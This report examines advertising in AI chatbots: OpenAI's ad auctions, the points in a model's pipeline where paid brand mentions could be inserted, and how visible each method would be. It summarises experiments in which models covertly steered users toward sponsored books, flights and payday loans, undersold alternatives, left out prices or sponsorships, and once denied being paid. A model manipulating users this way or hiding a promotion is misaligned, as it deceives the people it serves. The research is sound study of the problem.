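Platforms can discourage AI spam by labeling it or by no longer paying for it. YouTube and TikTok require creators to label realistic AI-generated video, and Meta adds an "AI info" label to some images and videos on Facebook and Instagram. TikTok also applies labels automatically, partly by reading a provenance record that some AI tools attach to a file. This works only if the tool attaches the record and every later step preserves it. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms in 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and it did so in the video's description.

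Labels seem to affect people who see them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok's AI labels reduced engagement, and others in which people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate even when they were true. On LinkedIn, posts with undisclosed AI writing got slightly more engagement. A rule that relies on honest disclosure therefore puts creators who follow it at risk of losing viewers to those who don't.

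Payment rules target the spammer's motive more directly. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn ad money, under a policy it now calls "inauthentic content". YouTube still allows AI, so its reviewers have to decide whether a video adds anything, as Google's do with mass-produced web pages. Meta announced the same month that Facebook accounts which repeatedly reuse other people's work would lose both payments and reach. Kapwing's 278 channels were still online several months after YouTube's change, but that doesn't show whether they were still earning ad money. A channel that has lost its payments can stay up and make money from links or from being sold.

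The platforms have mixed motives on AI slop (low-quality AI content). *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) points out that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram fund it through creator payments while building AI tools that make it easier to produce. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has named managing slop as a priority for 2026.

Many platforms say they demote posts that beg for engagement. On LinkedIn, posts that asked for comments still got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, and authors who relied most on AI asked for comments about three times as often as those who relied on it least. Platforms also tend to catch one copy of a post at a time. DiResta and Goldstein found a Facebook image with more than a million engagements that was labeled "False information" after fact-checkers in Congo identified it as AI-generated. Similar images on other Pages had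 no label.

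## How a chatbot could be paid to mention a brand

A brand that plants comments on Reddit hopes that a chatbot will find and repeat them. Paying the chatbot's operator for a mention would be simpler, because the operator controls what the model reads and what reaches the user. OpenAI, which runs the most widely used chatbot, sells advertising but says that it doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers. Some writers expect that chatbot companies will eventually sell mentions in the answers too.

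### The argument for covert advertising

The argument has four premises:

1. A free chatbot is expensive to run, so its operator needs income from someone other than the user.
2. The same model can answer a question and promote a product in the same voice.
3. The model can adapt its wording to each user, who may already have told it a budget, a worry or a shortlist.
4. Nothing on the page needs to mark the promotion, because a paid sentence looks like any other sentence.

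If all four hold, the operator has a motive and the means to sell mentions that users can't recognize as ads.

In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), Bruce Schneier and a data scientist imagine someone planning a vacation with an AI agent. The traveler can't tell whether the agent recommends a hotel chain because its hotels are suitable or because the chain pays for every mention. Wu and Bao's more technical *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes static ads, which look the same to everyone and sit apart from the content, from "generative advertisements", which a model writes partly from sponsored material. For example, a new shoe company could pay to have ChatGPT or a rival chatbot discuss its product alongside established brands when someone asks for running shoes under $100.

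Their other examples go beyond shopping questions. A coding assistant could build a program around a commercial product when a free one would do, and the user might never check that choice. A scientific publisher could pay to have an AI research assistant favor its journals.

The premise about income is the easiest to dispute. Fortune (2026) describes the cost of running the best models as a reason for ads in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says that ads help fund its free service. But this is a reason to sell ads, which could be labeled. The need for ad income may also be overstated. Schneier and his co-author write that Google's advertising model is really the only way to make money on search, but OpenAI expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, with only a small part coming from ads.

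Few people dispute that one model can both answer questions and promote brands, but an operator doesn't have to build its service that way. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to infer what a user wants from several messages, run ad auctions and place the ads.

The essay is right that chatbots can adapt to each user, but that doesn't establish how well the adaptation persuades. Schneier and his co-author cite a review of 121 randomized trials, which found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior, and a later review of eight studies, which found no significant difference between the two. Matching human persuaders is a weaker claim than the essay's suggestion that chatbots could influence people far more than search ads do. Neither review's result comes from paid mentions,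 which researchers have tested separately.

The last premise is correct about the text a user sees, but the promotion may still leave evidence elsewhere, because the operator has to insert it into the answer and bill someone for it.

### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. They appear as cards below ChatGPT's response, each with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short description and an image. Logged-in adults on the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan can see them, but subscribers to more expensive plans don't. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company always labels ads as sponsored, keeps them visually separate from the answer and doesn't let them influence it. Advertisers see total views and clicks but no conversations. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. At launch, OpenAI kept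 ads away from subjects such as health and politics.

An advertiser writes a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations in which its ad would be useful, instead of bidding on keywords as it would with a search engine. OpenAI's system compares the hint, the ad and the page it links to with the current conversation, and also with earlier chats if the user's settings allow it. AdExchanger quotes an OpenAI executive's estimate that around 20% of questions have direct commercial intent. The executive also regards questions from people who aren't yet buying anything, such as when to visit the Alps, as useful to advertisers.

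*LLM Ads Explained*, a guide for marketers, says that OpenAI's pilot required advertisers to commit $200,000 and charged about $60 per thousand impressions. That rate was nearly 14 times the $4.42 average that the ANA reported for its members in early 2026. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system and let advertisers pay by the click. It now recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click.

The business grew quickly after that. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on August 31, put ad revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion, which is recent income projected over a full year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 the company was selling ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries for the same date and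 only 20,000 advertisers for late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the annualized rate at $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30. The latest rate may not last beyond the shopping season.

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's goals as $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. OpenAI will almost certainly miss the 2026 goal. Even if ads had brought in money at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch through August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion throughout December, the total for 2026 would be only about $1.3 billion. The December rate is equivalent to $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, compared with $96 a year from one Go subscription.

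OpenAI reported in March that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish the measures. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an AI agent sponsored by the business, as described in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Choi (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels this chat as advertising and keeps it apart from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's original conversation. So a language model is already promoting products in ChatGPT, but in a separate chat that the user chose to open.

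### How the auction chooses an ad

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the method for selecting ads as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the simplest auction of this type, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by a score for how well its ad fits the conversation, and the advertiser with the highest result wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to choose a kettle, and two advertisers want the card below the answer. (The numbers are invented.)

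| Advertiser | Highest bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department store | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Kettle maker | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The kettle maker wins despite its lower bid. Its price is the store's score divided by its own relevance:

price = 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click

This rule gives both companies a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. If the kettle maker lowered its bid to $2.60, it would still win and still pay $2.50. If it bid less than $2.50, it would lose a click worth $3 to it. The store could win by bidding more than $6, but it would then pay 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = $6 for a click worth only $5.

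The operator also gains from weighting by relevance. If relevance is the chance that the user clicks, the kettle ad earns 0.8 × $2.50 = $2.00 each time it appears. If the system had ignored relevance, the store would have won at a price of $3 per click and the operator would have earned only 0.4 × $3 = $1.20. (Real click rates are far lower, but only the ratio between them matters here.)

OpenAI doesn't publish its exact formula. It says the system is meant to maximize value for both advertisers and users, so the score may also depend on, for example, how often people dismiss an ad. It doesn't say how it measures relevance or whether there is a minimum price. In February, before it introduced per-click bidding, the company said only that it would show the most relevant ad first.

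The same auction could sell a sentence inside the answer. The kettle maker would then pay to be mentioned in ChatGPT's advice on which kettle to buy, whereas a card leaves that advice unchanged.

### What the rivals do

Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic have reached different decisions about ads, and some have changed their minds.

| Company | Ads with AI answers | Changes and plans |
|---|---|---|
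| OpenAI | Labeled cards below answers, on the free and Go plans | Started in February 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads combined with AI "unsettling" |
| Google | Ads in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search | Said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Ads in its Copilot chatbot | Places ads from advertisers' existing campaigns automatically |
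| Perplexity | None | Launched sponsored answers in November 2024, later ended them |
| Anthropic | None in Claude | Made OpenAI's move into ads the theme of its first Super Bowl campaign |

Most of the Google, Microsoft and Perplexity entries come from *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), whose author last reviewed them in August 2026. Google and Microsoft can show ads from a business's existing search campaigns with AI answers if the campaigns qualify. The advertiser can't opt out of only those placements, so a business may be advertising there without having decided to.

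Perplexity is the most useful case for testing the premise about income, because it tried ads and gave them up. Its executives told the Financial Times that sponsored placements could make users doubt the whole answer, and the company turned to subscriptions and business customers. Anthropic doesn't sell ads in Claude either, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. Yang (2026), on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic mocked OpenAI's move into ads and built its Super Bowl campaign around it. But both companies have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so they don't show that subscriptions could pay for a free service used by a billion people. Policies can also change, as Perplexity's did in less than two years and OpenAI's did in the opposite direction.

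### Where a paid mention could enter an answer

An operator that wanted to sell brand mentions could add them at any of six points, from the model's training text to the editing of a finished answer.

**Training data.** A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. The developer chooses that text, although outsiders influence it by publishing pages that crawlers collect. A developer paid by a kettle brand could add favorable articles about the brand, or repeat existing ones to give them more weight. The preference would become part of the model's general knowledge, and an answer that reflected it would have no source to cite. The evidence would be in the developer's training files and its contract with the brand. This would be a poor advertising product because the advertiser would have to wait until the developer trained a new model, nobody could reliably count the resulting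 mentions, and the developer couldn't remove the preference when the campaign ended.

**Fine-tuning.** After the main training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Examples that recommend a particular brand would teach the model to recommend it too. The developer normally controls this step, but some developers sell access to it, so a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model could also use it. The training examples would be evidence of this, as would a sudden change in recommendations between two versions of a model, which outsiders can find by asking both the same questions.

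Fine-tuning could also introduce a bias without anyone paying for it. Wu and Bao point out that developers train on users' reactions to past answers, some of which might contain ads. If the ads stay in the data, the model may learn to recommend the brands even after the advertisers have stopped paying. If the developer removes them, a user's comment on a product may refer to something no longer in the conversation, which could teach the model to invent things.

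**Hidden instructions.** Most chatbots receive text called a system prompt before the user's first message. An operator could add a line telling the model to suggest a certain kettle when kettles come up. The operator can change the prompt in minutes and use different versions for different users. A business that builds an assistant on a model rented from OpenAI or another developer can also write its own system prompt. A secret instruction could leak, because it is stored in plain words on the operator's servers and users sometimes get chatbots to reveal such text.

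**Retrieved documents.** When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the operator's software chooses which pages the model reads and could include an advertiser's text. Wu and Bao sketch a system in which the model looks up ordinary information and sponsored material at the same time, possibly after an auction, and the software then adds the ads to what the model reads. The operator's logs would list the documents, and the answer might cite one of them, which would give the user a clue.

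Publishers have started to sell something close to this. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes how TIME magazine makes versions of articles for AI crawlers that include information sponsored by brands. Perplexity has reportedly blocked this material from influencing its models and called the practice potential "cloaking", which means showing machines something different from what people see. TIME can label the text as sponsored, but a chatbot's summary may omit the label. This is a planted recommendation because the brand pays the publisher and not the chatbot's operator, who may not know about the payment.

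**Word-by-word generation.** A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a probability and then picking one. The operator's software can change those probabilities before the choice. Suppose the model is about to name a kettle and gives Brand A a 10% chance, Brand B 30% and everything else 60%. If the operator triples Brand A's weight, its chance becomes 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. Nothing about the brand needs to appear in the prompt or the retrieved pages. An outsider couldn't detect the change from a single answer, because the unaltered model would sometimes have named Brand A too. They would have to ask the question many times and know how often the unaltered model names each brand, which normally only the operator would know.

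**Later rewriting.** A second model could work a brand into a finished answer. The chatbot's operator can do this, and so can an app or browser extension that passes the chatbot's answers to the user. Anyone who has both versions can quickly find the promotion by comparing them, but the user sees only the final one.

The need to bill advertisers would limit which of these methods an operator could use. Wu and Bao argue that advertisers must be able to trust that their ads ran when the operator says they did, and that an operator running auctions must be able to insert ads in real time. Placing mentions in training data meets neither requirement. Hidden instructions, retrieved documents and rewriting meet them much better, but they also leave written records. The mentions that would be hardest for outsiders to trace are therefore also the hardest to sell in large numbers. An operator could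 still sell one brand a single large contract that didn't require counting individual mentions. A user who has only the answer would lack the best evidence, which is on the operator's servers.

### Auctions for text that a model is still writing

Economists and computer scientists have designed auctions for ads inside generated text. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues describe an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over each word. Their main application is writing ads, such as a joint ad for an airline and a beach resort, rather than general chatbot answers.

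Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives a probability p to every possible next word, and submits one bid b. The auctioneer can combine two such models by taking an average weighted by the bids:

q(word) = (b₁ × p₁(word) + b₂ × p₂(word)) ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

Suppose the airline's model gives the word "flight" a probability of 0.6 and the resort's model gives it 0.1. If the airline bids $2 and the resort $1, the combined probability is (1.2 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.43. If the airline raises its bid to $4, the combined probability becomes (2.4 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.5. A higher bid always moves the result toward the probability given by the bidder's own model. Duetting and colleagues prove that they need a property of this kind for a second-price rule, in which a winner pays roughly the smallest bid that would have produced the same word. They don't need to know how much each possible sentence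 is worth to an advertiser, and no advertiser could list all those values.

The method has practical problems as a way to pay for a chatbot. It runs several models for every word, which makes each answer more expensive. It also blends the advertisers' preferences into the whole text, so an honest operator would have to label the entire answer as an ad. Readers have no bid, and although the operator could add its own unsponsored model to the mixture with a large weight, it would have to decide how much weight to give their interests.

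*Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval-based system that holds an auction for each segment of an answer, which may be a paragraph or the whole text. The system picks an ad at random, with a probability proportional to bid times relevance, and gives it to the model that writes the segment. In the kettle example, the kettle maker scores 2.4 and the department store 2.0, so the kettle maker has a 55% chance of being picked (2.4 ÷ 4.4) and the department store 45%. The ordinary auction would choose the kettle maker every time.

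The random choice spreads the mentions among advertisers. The researchers show that these probabilities maximize what they call logarithmic social welfare, a measure that rises with total value to advertisers but falls sharply if any of them has almost no chance of being mentioned. They also work out the payments that make it best for each advertiser to bid its true value. One way to get such payments is to multiply each score by a random factor and then run the second-price auction as before. Whatever the random factors are, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so it gains nothing by bidding above or below its true value.

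Under this rule, the kettle maker would pay an average of about $1.11 per click in the auctions it won, and the store about $2.00. If relevance is again the chance of a click, the operator would earn about $0.85 per showing, compared with $2.00 in the ordinary auction. The loss would be smaller with more bidders. An operator would accept the loss only if it valued variety, for example because users tire of the same brand or because small advertisers leave when they never win.

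Wu and Bao's system also makes ads easier to label, because the operator knows which ad it assigned to which paragraph. The auction works the same way whether or not the operator tells the user. The bidding rules don't protect the quality of the answer either, so Wu and Bao propose a separate condition that an answer with ads be at least a fraction α as useful as the answer without them, where α is at most 1. With α set at 0.95, an operator could make answers up to 5% less useful. Someone would still have to measure usefulness, and the operator would have an interest in overstating how useful the answers with ads are.

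### Whether operators would gain by hiding ads

An operator would blend ads into answers mainly because it could probably charge more for them. *LLM Ads Explained* tells marketers that readers take a brand named in the answer as the system's own judgment, but not one on a card below it. It also warns them against paying to appear beside a recommendation for a competitor. A company whose competitor is recommended would presumably pay well to be in the answer itself. An answer also has room for only a few cards before they annoy people, which limits how many ads an operator can sell. Ad-blocking software can remove a card but not a phrase within a sentence.

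Reputation is the strongest reason to keep ads and answers apart. Schneier and his co-author already describe widespread speculation among users who think they see paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. A confirmed case would make users doubt even the unpaid recommendations. A program with 100,000 advertisers would also be difficult to keep secret, because each advertiser would have to know what it was buying.

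Most of OpenAI's income also comes from subscriptions and business customers, who could leave if they stopped trusting the answers. If the company expects $35 billion this year and ads were to bring in $3 billion of it, the other $32 billion would come from elsewhere. If hidden mentions doubled the ad income, losing a little more than 9% of the other income would cancel the gain. This estimate is rough because it compares a full-year forecast with a recent rate, but it suggests that covert advertising would not be worth the risk for OpenAI at present. Paying customers might also care less than this assumes, particularly if the mentions appeared only in the free version.

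Paid mentions also carry legal risk, because regulators in many countries require companies to disclose paid promotion. These rules are harder to enforce against text that differs for every user than against a fixed ad.

These reasons are weaker for some operators. A small app that rents a model from a larger company may have no subscribers and little reputation to lose. The balance could change at OpenAI too. If ads brought in the $100 billion a year it hopes for by 2030, a change that made them 10% more profitable would be worth $10 billion, more than three times the ad business's current annual rate. The change could be gradual. OpenAI has promised that its answers will always remain independent, and it plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. It could do both, as Sponsored Agents suggest, as long as users can still tell who is talking to them.

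## Whether chatbots steer people to sponsored products, and whether people notice

A chatbot operator would gain from selling hidden mentions of sponsored products only if they change what people choose without most users noticing. No large operator says it sells such mentions, so researchers have studied both questions using chatbots they set up themselves.

### A bookshop with secret sponsors

In the largest test, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book free. The average price was $7.40. Software picked one in five of the books shown at random and treated it as sponsored, so on average a sponsored book suited the reader as well as the others did. Each participant used one of five versions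 of the shop:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top and no labels.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalog's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** the same chatbot, but it wrote the descriptions itself. Its instructions were to push people strongly toward the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
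- **Labeled persuasion:** a similar chatbot, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to persuade people so subtly that they wouldn't notice.

The researchers randomly assigned each chat user one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

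| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after learning about the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
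| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Placing sponsored books at the top of a search page had almost no effect, since someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat added 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. If 26.8% of people would have chosen a sponsored book without persuasion, as in the chat-placement group, the chatbot redirected nearly half of the rest. The five models did not differ significantly.

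The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by an estimated 5.7 points, with an interval from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Labels may help somewhat, but they left most of the effect in place. The labeled and hidden versions ran in February 2026, a few weeks after the other three, so the comparison is slightly weaker than if all the groups had been tested at the same time.

Hiding the persuasion reduced its effect by about 60%. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion added 34.4 points and hidden persuasion added 13.8.

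### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones the system seemed to favor. Their score was the share of marked books that were sponsored. Anyone who said no scored zero.

The score is therefore the share of people who reported bias multiplied by the average share of the books they marked that were sponsored. In the persuasion group, these were 22.3% and 80.1%, which gives the 17.9% in the table. People seldom noticed the steering, but those who did usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. In the hidden group, the two shares were 14.6% and 68.0%.

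Some people report bias whatever they see. In the search group, 11.7% reported it, but only 24.4% of the books they marked were sponsored, about what guessing would produce. In the hidden group, 14.6% reported bias, not significantly more than in the search group, so hiding the persuasion brought reports of bias down to roughly the level of an ordinary search page.

The question about bias works less well for the labeled group. All of them had received a warning, yet only 39.9% said they had noticed bias. Some may have seen the labels and recognized the books as ads without thinking the chatbot was biased. People in the other groups who noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm but agreed with it would probably also have answered no. The score measures how many people thought something was wrong, which may be fewer than the number who noticed the sales pitch.

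### Underselling the other books

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues identified six techniques for promoting a book and five for discouraging people from choosing one. Three language models then labeled every book description in the 1,207 conversations with a persuading chatbot, and a technique counted only if all three found it.

In the persuasion group, exaggerated praise was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Appeals to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Claims that contradicted the catalog were rare, differing by 3 points. The other books were 55 points more likely to come with a caveat or warning, and 42 points more likely to get a flat description that gave no reason to read them. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an alternative.

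Underselling the alternatives had the strongest link with people's choices. If a model attached caveats to all the alternatives and none to the sponsored books, the reader was about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than if it had treated them alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Exaggerated praise had no significant link with choices, but nearly every sponsored book received it, so there was little variation to measure. These are correlations, because the models chose their techniques as the conversation went on, and a reader who was easy to convince may have prompted the models to use more of them.

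The hidden chatbot described the sponsored book and the others more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8 and the gap in length from 67 words to 29, which probably explains much of why it persuaded fewer people. The models slanted the text almost as much with labels as without them. That may be one reason the labels did so little, since a reader who distrusts the labeled book has no reason to distrust the lukewarm descriptions of the others.

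### Whether people stood by their choice

Participants could then keep the book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.8% kept it, depending on the version, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot really convinced people, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money.

That conclusion depends partly on the study's design. The sponsored books were chosen at random from the books that matched each request, so people who followed the chatbot probably got a book about as good as the one they would have picked themselves and had little to regret. About two thirds of participants also gave up their book for $1, though the books' average price was $7.40, which suggests that the choice didn't matter much to them.

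The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by 1.2 points with search. In the unlabeled persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first kept the book, or about one in six, switched to the money, while 5 people switched the other way. The fall was just as large in the labeled group, whose members already knew that some books were sponsored. They may not have realized until then how strongly the chatbot had been promoting those books.

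The experiment included no question after the disclosure about whether these people would use the chatbot again, which an operator worried about its reputation would want to know. Before the disclosure, people who had talked to a persuading chatbot rated their experience as highly as those whose chatbot gave neutral descriptions.

### Ads worked into ordinary replies

People expect recommendations when they ask a chatbot for a book, but they also use chatbots to draft letters and plan meals. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of use in *GenAI Advertising*, with 179 people who believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. Participants did writing and planning tasks on a website that looked like ChatGPT, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes.

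The software behind the site assigned each request a topic and built a profile of the user from the conversation. It then picked one of ten products for that topic at random and instructed the model, either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, to work it subtly into the reply. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply. On average, the chatbot advertised about eight times per conversation.

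Depending on the ad group, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant noticed the names of two online-learning companies and assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

Users rated GPT-4o with unlabeled ads the most credible and helpful of all the versions, even above GPT-4o without ads. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Ratings were lower when the ads included the link. But each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 users, too few to say much about differences in ratings between them.

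The ads were most obvious when they didn't fit the task. In one participant's cover letter, for example, the chatbot wrote that the applicant used Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, often telling it to remove them. GPT-4o usually did, but GPT-3.5 had trouble removing them. One person asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no.

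Tang and Shin (2026) say in a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that the ads influenced people's choices about products. The evidence is self-reported, since the study didn't record purchases. For example, 21 people said they would act on the chatbot's suggestions, but that number includes people who had seen no ads. The article also says that ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. In the original paper, the results depend on the kind of test. On six tests with right or wrong answers, the version with ads did about as well on four and slightly worse on two, including a general knowledge test where the score fell from 64.6% to 62.2%. The drop was sharper on a seventh test, in which another language model rated the replies and the version with ads scored lower in every category.

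### Whether models put a sponsor ahead of the user

The chatbots in both experiments were instructed to promote products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when an operator only encourages them to. They gave 23 models the role of a travel-booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favor certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

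Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those whose requests suggested they were poor. In a variation where users could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time.

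A travel site's operator could fairly defend promoting its partners, as a shop assistant promotes the store's own brand, but less so when the model leaves out what the customer needs to know. In another test, the user had asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and every model at least sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. None stated anything false about either flight, but when they mentioned the alternative, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time.

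The models that served users best on one measure did not always do so on another. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

The most worrying test involved payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote well-known payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit, so the model could easily have justified leaving them out. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders in at least 60% of their replies, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in 1% or fewer.

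Most of the models tested recommended sponsored flights less often when told to act only in the customer's interest. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended them more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. An operator that wants to protect its users therefore has to test its instructions on the model it uses. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, so the ranking is probably out of date.

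### Asking for a comparison table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Unlike the original study, they also tested adding requests of at most 30 tokens to the user's message.

| Request added to the flight question | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
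|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Make a neutral table of all flights, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The paper's title attributes the result to the table, but the request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open-weight models. The sponsored flight was always the expensive one in this test, so asking for the cheapest effectively ruled it out. The same request could help a sponsor whose product was both the cheapest and the worst.

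A table also works best for facts such as prices and departure times, which the user's message already contained. For books, the most useful column would say why the reader might enjoy each one, and the same chatbot that had played down the alternatives would write it.

The payday-loan result was as bad as in the original study. The two OpenAI models suggested a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a comparison table wouldn't help here, because a person in financial distress can't shop around. They didn't test this, and a table that compared the costs of payday and credit-union loans might well help some people.

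Their count relied on keywords, so it included any reply that warned against the lenders by name. They read 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish such a low rate. If the error were 10%, the open-weight models would still have promoted the loans in about 86% of trials.

Because there are thousands of replies, researchers use another language model to judge which flight each one recommends, and the replication also shows that the percentages depend heavily on this judge. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, GPT-4o mini 71%, and an open-weight judge 65%. An early version of the replication found only 4.7%, because the judging model reached its output limit before giving a verdict. The finding that 18 of 23 models favored the sponsor more than half the time might therefore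 change with a different judge. The effect of asking for a table hardly depended on the judge.

### How far the results apply to real chatbots

OpenAI sells labeled cards below ChatGPT's answer and says that advertisers can't influence the answer itself, so the 61.2% from the bookshop experiment is not an estimate of what ChatGPT's ads do. The closest version in the experiment is chat placement, which listed the sponsored book first with a neutral description. Its result was not statistically significantly better than that of an ordinary search page, but it had no labels, so it isn't a close match either.

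Labelled persuasion is more like OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, the chats users can open by clicking an ad. But those users know they are talking to a single advertiser's agent, whereas the bookshop's chatbot was supposed to help people compare books. A retailer's own shopping assistant may be the nearest real equivalent, if the retailer instructs it to push the products with the highest margins.

The experiments also don't show whether people would pay double on a chatbot's advice. The flight tests measured recommendations that would cost the user hundreds of dollars, but no traveler had to decide whether to follow them. The bookshop experiment measured real choices, but the books were free and the sponsored ones were as suitable as the rest. People would probably resist more when they can see both prices. They might resist less with products whose quality is hard to judge, such as insurance,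 but none of these experiments tested that.

Paid participants may also be easier to steer than real customers. The bookshop study paid a flat $2 and took about 11 minutes, so participants had little reason to keep looking once the chatbot had praised a book. But real ads could be more persuasive, because advertisers would pay to reach people who already want their kind of product, while the bookshop chose its sponsored books at random.

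Each participant also used the chatbot only once. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might come to trust it more, or might eventually notice that it always recommends the same brand. The frequency of ads matters too. The bookshop's chatbot promoted a book every time it showed a selection, and the chatbot in the writing tasks was set to advertise in every reply where the product was even remotely relevant. An operator that advertised once a week would change fewer choices, but its users would be much less likely to spot a pattern.

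## Labels, laws and software that could expose paid mentions

Most people in the experiments didn't notice when a chatbot steered them, so exposing paid mentions falls largely to regulators, auditors and software. To see what the law already covers, suppose a traveler asks a chatbot where to stay in Lisbon, and it recommends a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's operator, without mentioning the payment.

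### The US ban on deception

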